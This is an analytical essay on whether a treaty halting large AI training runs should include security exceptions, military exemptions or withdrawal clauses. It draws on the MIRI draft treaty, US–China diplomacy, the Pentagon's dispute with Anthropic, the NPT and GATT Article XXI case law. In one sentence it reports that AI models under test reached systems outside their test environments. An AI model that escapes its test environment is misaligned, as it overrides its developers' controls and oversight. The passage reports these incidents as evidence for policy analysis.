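# National security exceptions and military exemptions in a treaty to halt AI training

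## Three ways out of a treaty to halt AI training

A treaty to halt AI training would commit states to stop training AI models above a stated size, and to stop developers under their control from doing so. No such treaty exists, but people have begun to draft them. A government that joined one may come to believe that its national security requires what it has promised to give up, a problem familiar to negotiators of trade and arms control treaties. Existing treaties deal with this through three kinds of clause. A security exception lets a party set aside a duty when its security requires it, while remaining a party. A military exemption puts defence or government activity outside the treaty's duties from the start. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave the treaty, usually after giving notice.

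A defence ministry that wanted to train a model during a halt might use any of these three routes, and would end up with the same model. The routes differ in how much the ministry has to disclose, what inspectors may look at, and what other governments may do about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that makes these differences easier to see. It has fifteen articles with commentary and was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The MIRI draft presents its numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

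### How a halt measures training

A modern AI model consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. The computer runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The computation consists of additions and multiplications, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total for a run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually performs per second, times the number of seconds.

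The MIRI draft measures a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Two thousand H100s at the same efficiency would reach 10^24 in about six days.

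The size of a training run is a proxy for what the model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. A given amount of computation also produces more capable models as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that has held since mid-2025, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would produce a model roughly as capable as one that took 4 or 5 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, which is about the size of the run behind DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. For this reason, the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods. Anyone drafting a military exemption would also have to decide whether government researchers may continue that research.

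None of this would be enforceable if anyone could do the computing unseen, but the chips it requires come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips inside them, on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow chips from the factories to the buildings where they end up, though China's emerging chip industry complicates this.

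Finding existing chips is harder. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably locate one with around 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Other governments therefore could not count on finding a ministry's cluster of 2,000 chips without help.

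### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sorts training runs by size and applies stricter rules to further training of an existing model (post-training) than to training a new one.

| Size of run (FLOP) | New model | Post-training of an existing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Report, approval on site, monitoring | Report, approval on site, monitoring |
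| 10^23 to 10^24 | Report, approval on site, monitoring | Ban |
| Above 10^24 | Ban | Ban |

The ban would immediately constrain the leading developers. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, so the ceiling is at least a factor of ten below the compute these developers were already using. The draft sets a lower limit for post-training because developers have publicly released the weights of many older models. No treaty can stop people from running those models, but it can try to stop them from making large improvements.

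To make the limits checkable, every set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. The current version of the rule includes memory because a definition that counted only operations per second would make it easier to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects almost no private individuals. It suits the 10^24 FLOP limit well, because a cluster just small enough to stay undeclared would take about two years to reach it, which is a long time to hide a run. It suits the post-training limit less well, because the same cluster could break the treaty by reaching 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks without being monitored.

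An Executive Council governs the arrangement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. Either can also veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a related text with the same FLOP limits and is easy to confuse with this one. Its council has fifteen members and decides by vote, so no single rival can block a decision.

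### One cyber-defence model under each clause

Suppose a halt with these limits is in force, and a state finds foreign intruders in the control systems of its power grid. Its defence ministry wants a model that can find and repair weaknesses faster than the intruders exploit them. It plans a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, on 2,000 H100s. The run would be three times the ban's threshold and take about two and a half weeks.

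If the treaty has a security exception, the ban still covers the ministry on the day it makes this plan. The government has to formally invoke the exception, and if the treaty requires notice, the other parties learn that it has done so. The rest of the treaty still applies. Inspectors keep their access to the state's other data centres, and whether they keep it at this one depends on the wording. The other parties must still meet their own obligations, but they can argue that the conditions for the exception are not met. Whether that argument succeeds depends on who decides. Under a self-judging clause, the invoking state does, and the United States has long read Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the best-known security exception, in this way.

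A government does not have to invoke a military exemption, because the treaty never covered the defence ministry's training run. The government owes no notice or reasons, the run needs no end date, and inspectors have no right to enter the building. Other governments learn of the run only if their intelligence services detect it. They cannot complain of a breach, because the run does not violate the treaty, but they can start runs of their own on the same terms. The line between military and civilian training is also unclear. A commercial developer might train the same model under a defence contract, and a government that wants the run to count as military has a strong incentive to sign one.

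Withdrawal is the broadest of the three because it ends all of a state's duties under the treaty, for its commercial developers as well as its defense ministry. The state must keep complying until the notice period ends, which gives the other parties a warning. After that, unless the treaty provides otherwise, inspections stop and the other parties can no longer monitor any of the state's AI training. The MIRI draft sets the notice period at twelve months, which is too long for a government responding to an intrusion into its power grid. Such a government might well be tempted to cheat instead. If it does leave, the remaining parties have to decide whether to stay in the halt without it.

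The clauses also affect one another. If a state wants to train a prohibited model and has no exception to invoke, it can only quit or cheat, so the treaty may lose a member over a single model. A state with a broad military exemption will hardly need the other two clauses.

Scher and colleagues give their treaty a withdrawal clause but no national security exception or military exemption. Each party promises not to conduct training runs above the limits, so the ban covers the ministry as it covers a company. Classified sites get lighter inspection but are not exempt from it. The technical body may authorise runs above 10^24 for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head deems safe. The ministry could apply for a permit, but China can veto one for an American ministry and the United States can veto one for a Chinese ministry. A military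 power is therefore unlikely to see the permit as a way out.

To stay within the limits, the ministry could take an existing model and post-train it on its own records of past intrusions. The 2,000 chips would use up the full 10^23 FLOP in about 14 hours, and it is uncertain whether the resulting model would be good enough against a capable attacker. Secrecy is a second difficulty. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the ministry must report all its training code and data, give the technical body's staff supervised access to them, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The draft has rules against copying and disclosure, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors near a file of everything they know about that rival's hackers. Some of the demand for an exemption therefore comes from a need for secrecy, which a higher FLOP limit for defence would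 not meet.

### The political position in late 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies publicly supported an AI slowdown, which the Atlantic Council analyzed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Two days after that analysis appeared, Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that the AI leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Politicians were also calling for stricter rules.

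The United States and China, the two governments at the centre of any halt, have agreed to much less. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI") and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the matching statements from both capitals. Trump also said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

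After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent reported one agreement on military matters, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI. It leaves them free to train models of any size, and a halt would have to cover that training.

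### The drafter's problem

Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies and armed forces, will join only if the agreement serves their national security and economic interests. A treaty with no way out would require these governments to promise, possibly for decades, that no emergency will ever justify a large training run. Some would refuse to sign. The drafters reply that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would find the political will, because a halt would then be a security interest in itself. They may be right, but Trump's reluctance in September rested on national advantage, and a drafter working now cannot assume that leaders will change their minds.

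A loose way out brings the major powers into the treaty but may let them carry on as before. When a state abuses a trade exception, its partners lose some exports. Under a halt, a single exempt training run could produce the system the treaty is meant to prevent, and government ownership of the chips would not make that system any safer. Even if no run goes that far, rivals that cannot see into each other's exempt facilities have to assume that training is going on inside, which gives each a reason to train as well. Companies would have stopped training while military programmes continued, quite possibly with the companies' surplus engineers and chips, and a government would find it hard to name anything it had gained by joining.

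## Deciding whether to exempt military and government training

Drafters have to decide whether the halt applies to armed forces and governments at all before they write limits on any exception. Europe's two binding AI instruments exclude defence, while draft treaties to halt AI training include it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 offers another model, in which most parties give up nuclear weapons and five keep them.

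### AI rules that leave defence out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 treats national security and defence differently. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. National defence is excluded entirely, with no conditions. A government that wanted to keep an AI project outside the treaty would therefore do better to classify it as defence than as intelligence.

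The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, is mainly a product-safety law. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by ministries or private contractors. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a company that sells one system to both an army and a hospital has to comply, according to the Act's recitals, and so does anyone who later moves a military system into civilian use. This is workable for a product law because regulators can step in when the system reaches the civilian market. Under a halt, that would be too late because the model would already have been trained.

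The UN General Assembly made a similar exclusion in August 2025, when it set up a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and limited its work to the non-military domain. The exclusion matters less here because the panel cannot stop anyone from training a model. But it leaves the panel with no mandate to report on military programmes, about which other governments know the least.

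These exclusions partly reflect limits on the organisations themselves. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its remit, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Neither body ruled that military AI is safe. The negotiators of a halt would not be limited in this way, and their work would be closer to arms control, which exists to bind armed forces. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons have no military exemption, because one would defeat their purpose. European AI law is good evidence that governments like to keep defence out of AI rules, but it is little guide to whether a halt could survive a military exemption.

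On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not an international agreement despite its name. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page voluntary pact in which the companies promise internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and board oversight. It creates no new regulatory requirements. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), a commentary in Pakistan's Express Tribune, faults the accord for failing to regulate autonomous weapons. The criticism is fair, but the accord is a poor precedent for a military exemption because it imposes no legal duties from which to exempt anyone.

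### Drafts that bind armed forces

Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty binds both ministries and companies, argue that a halt has to reach every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The same reasoning applies to ministries, because an exempt military programme would be another developer that keeps training. In the United States or China, that programme would start at the frontier.

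An earlier draft treaty for a global cap on training computation is more explicit. It would require its parties to prohibit the "civilian or military" development of AI systems above a threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in MIRI's ban. A government could hardly argue that this wording exempts its army. But the parties would also have to prohibit possessing and using such systems, so armed forces would lose models they already rely on. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications, which a defence ministry would find much easier to accept.

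### Exempting only some states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. These states may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections of its nuclear material. An AI treaty modelled on this would let the United States and China, and perhaps a few others, continue military training while everyone else stopped.

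Almost every state has joined the NPT, and it probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty did much less to restrain the states it exempted. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 40,000 warheads in 1970, when the treaty entered into force, to about 70,000 in 1986, and nearly all of them were American or Soviet.

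That record is discouraging for a halt. The exemption would free the two countries where most frontier development takes place, so it would cover the programmes most likely to produce superintelligence. It would also be more dangerous than the nuclear exemption, because states can keep a nuclear arsenal for decades without using it, and intend to, whereas the danger of a large training run comes from carrying it out. An unequal exemption might keep smaller states out of the race, which could become important as training gets cheaper, but the two leading countries would still be racing.

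China might not accept such a clause even if it named both countries. Mahmood argues that no two states of unequal strength have agreed to regulate a strategically critical technology in a way that took away the leader's overall advantage or held back the weaker state's development. The NPT did hold back weaker states, but it was a bargain among many countries and did not hold back the two main rivals. Mahmood estimates that China itself produces about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States. If that is roughly right, an exemption that gave both armed forces the same freedom on paper would let the American forces do far more AI training. China would therefore have reason to prefer a common ceiling or no treaty.

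### How far military AI depends on companies

An exemption for military training works only if inspectors can tell it apart from civilian training. This is already difficult in the United States, because the armed forces rely heavily on models that companies first trained for civilian use.

In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He directed officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The strategy also relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. One of its projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. By the end of August the portal offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as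 Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes plans to run Grok on classified networks too. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, and found close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

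A halt would cut off this supply of new models. The Pentagon could continue using the models it had, or ask the companies to keep training new ones for it. A military exemption in the treaty would make the second option legal, and the same engineers would probably do much of the exempt training in the same data centres as before.

In 2026 Anthropic, one of these suppliers, was in dispute with the Pentagon over the conditions it set on the use of its Claude models. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the armed forces and other security agencies used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully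 autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", a phrase that Hegseth had ordered officials to put into every contract for AI services. According to Amodei, officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to force the removal of its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on two separate legal grounds, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). An appeals court upheld the other on 25 September (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The vote was two to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient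 grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

By then the Pentagon was replacing Claude, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to finish the move for classified work within weeks. They could switch because several companies were training models of comparable ability. During a halt no new supplier would emerge, and an exempt government that wanted a larger model might try to order a company to train one. No one has tested whether the Defense Production Act authorizes such an order, but the threat to Anthropic suggests that officials would consider it.

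Governments own only a small part of the AI hardware. In a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025 (Pilz, Sanders et al., *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Governments, universities and mixed ventures held the rest. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and would miss a secret military cluster, so the government share could be higher.

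Even a small public-sector share of computing power is enough to break a halt. El Capitan, the largest public-sector machine in the data, had a little over a fifth of the performance of the largest company system and could exceed 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. The wording of an exemption also matters, because El Capitan supports work on American nuclear weapons but belongs to the Department of Energy. An exemption for the defence ministry would not cover it, while an exemption for government would also cover computers that have nothing to do with defence.

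Outsiders know less about China. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian firms and universities to share technology with the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined almost 3,000 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military and found private companies and civilian universities among the suppliers, alongside state-owned defence firms. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the military had used about 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt Llama, whose weights Meta had released, into a military assistant called ChatBIT. These reports show that the Chinese armed forces buy and adapt civilian AI, much as the American ones do, but not whether they also train large models of their own. A foreign government would need to know that before it agreed to exempt them.

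### Arguments for an exemption, and replies

A halt has to include the great powers, and supporters of an exemption can point out that these states sign agreements that contain one. The United States and Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. But great powers also join treaties that bind their armies. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Chemical weapons were easier to give up, because few generals still thought they needed them. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, so resistance to a halt would be much stronger. An exemption would overcome that resistance, but it would allow the training runs that the other parties most need to stop.

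Even with the exemption, a civilian halt would probably stop most current training for the first months, given the companies' 80 per cent share. After that, the result would depend on how quickly governments took over the idle data centres, and the treaty would do nothing to slow them down.

The fear that a rival will cheat has a precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had already given up its own offensive programme, and the convention has no routine inspections, which might have exposed the Soviet one. A defence planner could reasonably conclude that a state should keep training AI in case its rival does.

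Yet an exemption would make the rival's programme harder to judge. Under a full ban, any large run without a permit is a violation, whatever the model is for. With a military exemption, an intelligence service that found 50,000 chips on an army base would have to work out what the chips were being used to train and whether it was dangerous. I think the Soviet case supports inspections more than exemptions.

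A state can also protect itself by keeping chips and engineers ready to restart training if its rival cheats. But the same readiness shortens the time either side would need for a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability.

The need for secrecy justifies special inspection rules for classified sites, but a ministry can keep its secrets and still obey a FLOP limit.

Opponents of an exemption argue that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trains it. A ministry might answer that its facilities are better guarded than a company's. They may well be, which would help against thieves but not against a model that its own developers cannot control. There is also some reason to expect armed forces to accept more risk. Hegseth wrote in a memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their developers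 intend. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The memo is the stronger evidence because it is a general instruction about which risks to take, whereas soldiers have ordinary reasons to want a tool that will answer questions about weapons.

The other objection is that companies and governments can relabel civilian work as military. A treaty could borrow the EU's test and exempt only models for exclusively military use, which would stop a company from openly selling an exempt model to civilian customers. But the company could still apply the better training methods and staff experience it gained from the exempt project to its commercial work. To prevent that, inspectors would have to monitor the project, and a full exemption would keep them out.

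### Exempting use without exempting training

Armed forces can do much of what they want with AI by running existing models, without training new ones. A treaty could therefore exempt all military use of existing models and leave the limits on training intact. Scher and colleagues rely on the same distinction, since their monitoring starts by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The distinction is not always clear, because developers also run models to generate training data.

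Some military AI products already separate use from training. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon's special version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models. It also reports that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine, document-heavy tasks in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. Existing models could continue to do this work throughout a halt.

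Other projects do involve training. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier company to provide custom models for national security customers, and in September officials told Vincent about early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a larger step, in which companies would train copies of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Previously, models could read classified documents but not be trained on them. The training would take place in accredited data centres, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. It would first test the approach on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives a similar account. Both articles rely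 on MIT Technology Review, which cited a US defence official, and describe plans rather than completed training.

A halt could allow much of this training without any exemption. The MIRI draft does not require reporting of training that uses less than 10^22 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, a fragment of text about three-quarters of a word long. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time could therefore make one pass through about 17 billion tokens, or some 12 billion words, before reaching that limit. ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogues would be a tiny fraction of that text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and learns from its scores, can use far more computation, and a cyber-defence model that practised against simulated networks might well reach the limit. A drafter could ask a ministry to show which of its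 projects reach the limit before discussing an exemption for them.

The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026, which covers only the use of AI, is also loosely worded. In an interview quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent gave two versions of it. In the broader version, humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the narrower one, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which might leave it free to act alone in minor ones. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. The two countries had agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and they might settle the details in those talks.

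The understanding, as Bessent described it, does not limit the data that armed forces may train on or the number of chips they may own. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Either military could train the largest model in the world and comply by having an officer approve its major operations. That approval would also come too late to prevent accidents during development, which can happen without anyone ordering a military operation. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

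## How the trade-law security exception has been read: GATT Article XXI

If a halt binds armed forces as well as companies, some governments will ask for a security exception, and their lawyers will probably start from the one in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Twenty-three countries concluded the GATT in 1947 to lower tariffs and other trade barriers, and it is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members. Governments have argued over the meaning of Article XXI since 1949, and WTO panels have ruled on it since 2019.

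### The wording of the clause

Article XXI(b) lets a member depart from its GATT obligations to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its "essential security interests". The action must also meet at least one of three conditions: it relates to fissionable materials, which fuel reactors and bombs; it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly"; or it is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

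Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Article XXI(c) allows action under the UN Charter, such as sanctions that the Security Council orders.

Most of the argument is about what the words "which it considers" let a state decide for itself. On a narrow reading, the state decides only whether its action is necessary. A broader reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are, and Ikeda (2023) sorts the arguments for both readings. The United States applies the words to the list of circumstances as well, so the state would also decide whether an emergency exists.

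The difference would matter to a defence ministry that wants to train a cyber-defence model after intruders enter its country's power grid. On the narrow reading, a rival could ask a tribunal whether the intrusion amounts to an emergency, but not whether the ministry needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to respond. On the American reading, the tribunal could examine neither question.

### What the drafters wanted in 1947

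The clause began as part of a charter for an International Trade Organization, which never came into being. The draft of early 1947 did not contain the word "considers" (*The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI*, 2018). American negotiators added it that summer in Geneva, after arguing among themselves.

The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first panel report to interpret the clause, recounts this argument, drawing on archival work by the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde. The War Department's representative wanted every member to interpret the exception for itself, outside any dispute procedure. Others expected some countries to abuse that freedom. One delegate would rather have abandoned the whole charter than let countries escape it on the mere pretext of national security. The delegation voted against the War Department and then proposed a text that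 let each member decide whether an action was necessary but kept the list of circumstances.

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, use other internal papers to explain the odd phrase "emergency in international relations". An earlier version referred to an imminent threat of war. Officials replaced this with "international emergency" because they did not want a trade treaty to draw attention to preparations for war. They then changed the phrase again to make clear that an economic emergency would not qualify.

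Other delegations wanted to know what the phrase meant. At a meeting on 24 July the Dutch delegate asked whether the Netherlands could claim an emergency, because several countries had yet to sign peace treaties, and protect its farmers to secure its food supply. John Leddy replied for the United States that an exception for anything related to security "would permit anything under the sun", but a very tight one would prohibit measures that countries really needed. He had in mind the years from 1939 to 1941, when the United States rigidly controlled its trade although it had not yet entered the war.

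The Australian delegate asked whether the charter's dispute procedures would cover the exception. Leddy said they covered every article, and Australia withdrew its concern. Supporters of review can cite that answer, but opponents can cite his further statement that a member acting within the exception could not be accused of violating the charter and that a country it harmed could only seek some kind of redress.

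The best historical evidence for the American position is a US document of September 1947, which *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018) reproduces in part. It says that the new wording lets members apply the exceptions "as they themselves determine", and it links the change to the Senate Finance Committee. That is hard to reconcile with the War Department's defeat in July, unless it meant only that members would judge for themselves whether an action was necessary. It is also an American account of the text, whereas the other governments had agreed to a clause that Leddy had described to them as a balance.

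### Seventy years without a ruling

No panel interpreted Article XXI(b) before 2019. The GATT's members set up panels by consensus, so until a reform in 1989, a country could block a complaint against itself. Governments also rarely invoked the exception, and when they did, other governments mostly responded with speeches.

In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export controls discriminated against Eastern Europe. The United States cited national security and refused to name the goods it considered most strategic. Czechoslovakia lost the vote by 17 to 1. The British delegate said that every country must be the judge "in the last resort" of its own security, though it should take care not to undermine the agreement.

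Two years later the United States restricted imports of dairy products under the Defense Production Act, the statute that officials threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026. Congress had justified the restrictions by citing an emergency in international relations. Denmark replied that national security had little to do with cheese. The American government conceded that the restrictions broke the GATT and asked Congress to repeal them. One of its officials had warned that other countries would copy the excuse to keep out American farm products.

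In 1975 Sweden limited imports of shoes and rubber boots, saying it needed its own shoe industry in case of war. Other members doubted this, and Sweden announced in 1977 that it would drop the quotas on leather and plastic shoes.

Disputes that grew out of real conflicts did not clarify the law any further. In 1982, during the Falklands War, the European Communities, Canada and Australia stopped imports from Argentina and maintained that they did not have to justify this to anyone. GATT members later agreed to inform one another "to the fullest extent possible" of trade measures taken under Article XXI, but they did not settle what the article meant.

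In 1985 the United States imposed a complete trade embargo on Nicaragua. Nicaragua found it absurd that so small a country could threaten American security. The United States accepted a panel only on condition that the panel would not examine whether the invocation of Article XXI was valid. The GATT's members never adopted the panel's report, and the embargo lasted until 1990.

The 2019 WTO panel surveyed these episodes and found no common understanding of the clause. It did find that governments had shown restraint, mostly invoking the clause over armed conflict or an acute crisis that might lead to it. The concern about farm exports that an official raised in 1951 plausibly explains this restraint, since an exporting country has reason not to set a precedent that its customers could use to block its goods.

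### Ukraine's complaint against Russia

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. Over the next two years, Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods through its territory. From January 2016, trucks and trains carrying goods from Ukraine to Kazakhstan had to enter Russia from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, instead of directly from Ukraine. From July, Russia banned the transit of many goods. Ukraine complained to the WTO that September, because the GATT guarantees freedom of transit.

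Russia did not defend the restrictions under the transit rules. It argued that it alone could decide whether the exception applied, and that the panel therefore had no jurisdiction and could only record that Russia had invoked the exception. The United States, a third party in the dispute, argued for nearly the same result on different grounds. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction over the dispute but argued that no legal criteria existed for judging a state's view of its own security.

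The panel began by considering whether it had jurisdiction. International tribunals can decide this for themselves, and the WTO's dispute rules make no special provision for security cases. Russia's objection therefore depended on the meaning of Article XXI(b), which the panel had to interpret first.

The panel admitted that the grammar allows "which it considers" to govern the whole clause, including the list. But it reasoned that the list exists to limit a member's discretion, and would limit nothing if members could decide for themselves whether they met its conditions. The panel also considered whether an outsider can establish the listed circumstances. It treated the existence of a war, or of a link between a measure and a shipment of arms, as an objective fact. It treated an emergency the same way, though as less clearly defined.

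The panel then considered the purpose of the GATT, which is to give traders secure and predictable conditions. A member's obligations would not be secure if they depended only on its own will. The panel used the 1947 records only to confirm the conclusion it had drawn from the text.

The panel defined an "emergency in international relations" as open or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they give rise to military and defence interests or threaten law and order.

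The panel treated the first half of the clause much more leniently. Essential security interests concern the basic functions of a state: protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each member can generally define its own interests, but must do so in good faith and cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. It must also describe the interest clearly enough to show it is genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific this description has to be.

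Good faith also applies to the link between the interest and the measure. The panel asked only whether the measure was so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly believe the state had adopted it for security. If the measure passes that test, the state alone decides whether it is necessary. This is a large concession, since it stops a panel from asking whether a less restrictive measure would have done the job, which it can ask under the GATT's general exceptions for matters such as public health.

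### Why Russia won

The panel rejected Russia's argument that it lacked jurisdiction, but ruled in Russia's favour. The UN General Assembly had recognised in December 2016 that the situation between Russia and Ukraine involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia because of it. The panel found this enough to establish an emergency. It did not consider who had caused the emergency, so Russia could rely on one that began with its own annexation of Crimea.

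Russia said little about its security interests. It described a "hypothetical" in which a neighbouring country suffered unrest and lost control of its border, and pointed to a Ukrainian document that mentioned the annexation and the war. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the interests of a state in a conflict on its border are fairly obvious. The transit restrictions affected trade across that border, so a link with security was at least plausible. The panel added that in normal times Ukraine would have had a good case that the restrictions broke the transit rules.

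Ukraine argued instead that Russia was punishing it for choosing a trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the 2016 measures were an immediate response to that agreement, but regarded Ukraine's turn to the EU as part of the same breakdown in relations. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen call this reasoning circular. They conclude from their economic analysis that the restrictions had obvious commercial motives, which a stricter panel would have weighed. They still think the panel's reading fits the clause's legal design.

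As their criticism shows, the plausibility test excludes little once two countries are in open conflict, because almost any measure one takes against the other will have some connection with the emergency, even if it also serves an economic purpose. A tribunal that applied the same test to a halt on AI training would probably accept a training run by either country if the run had some military use.

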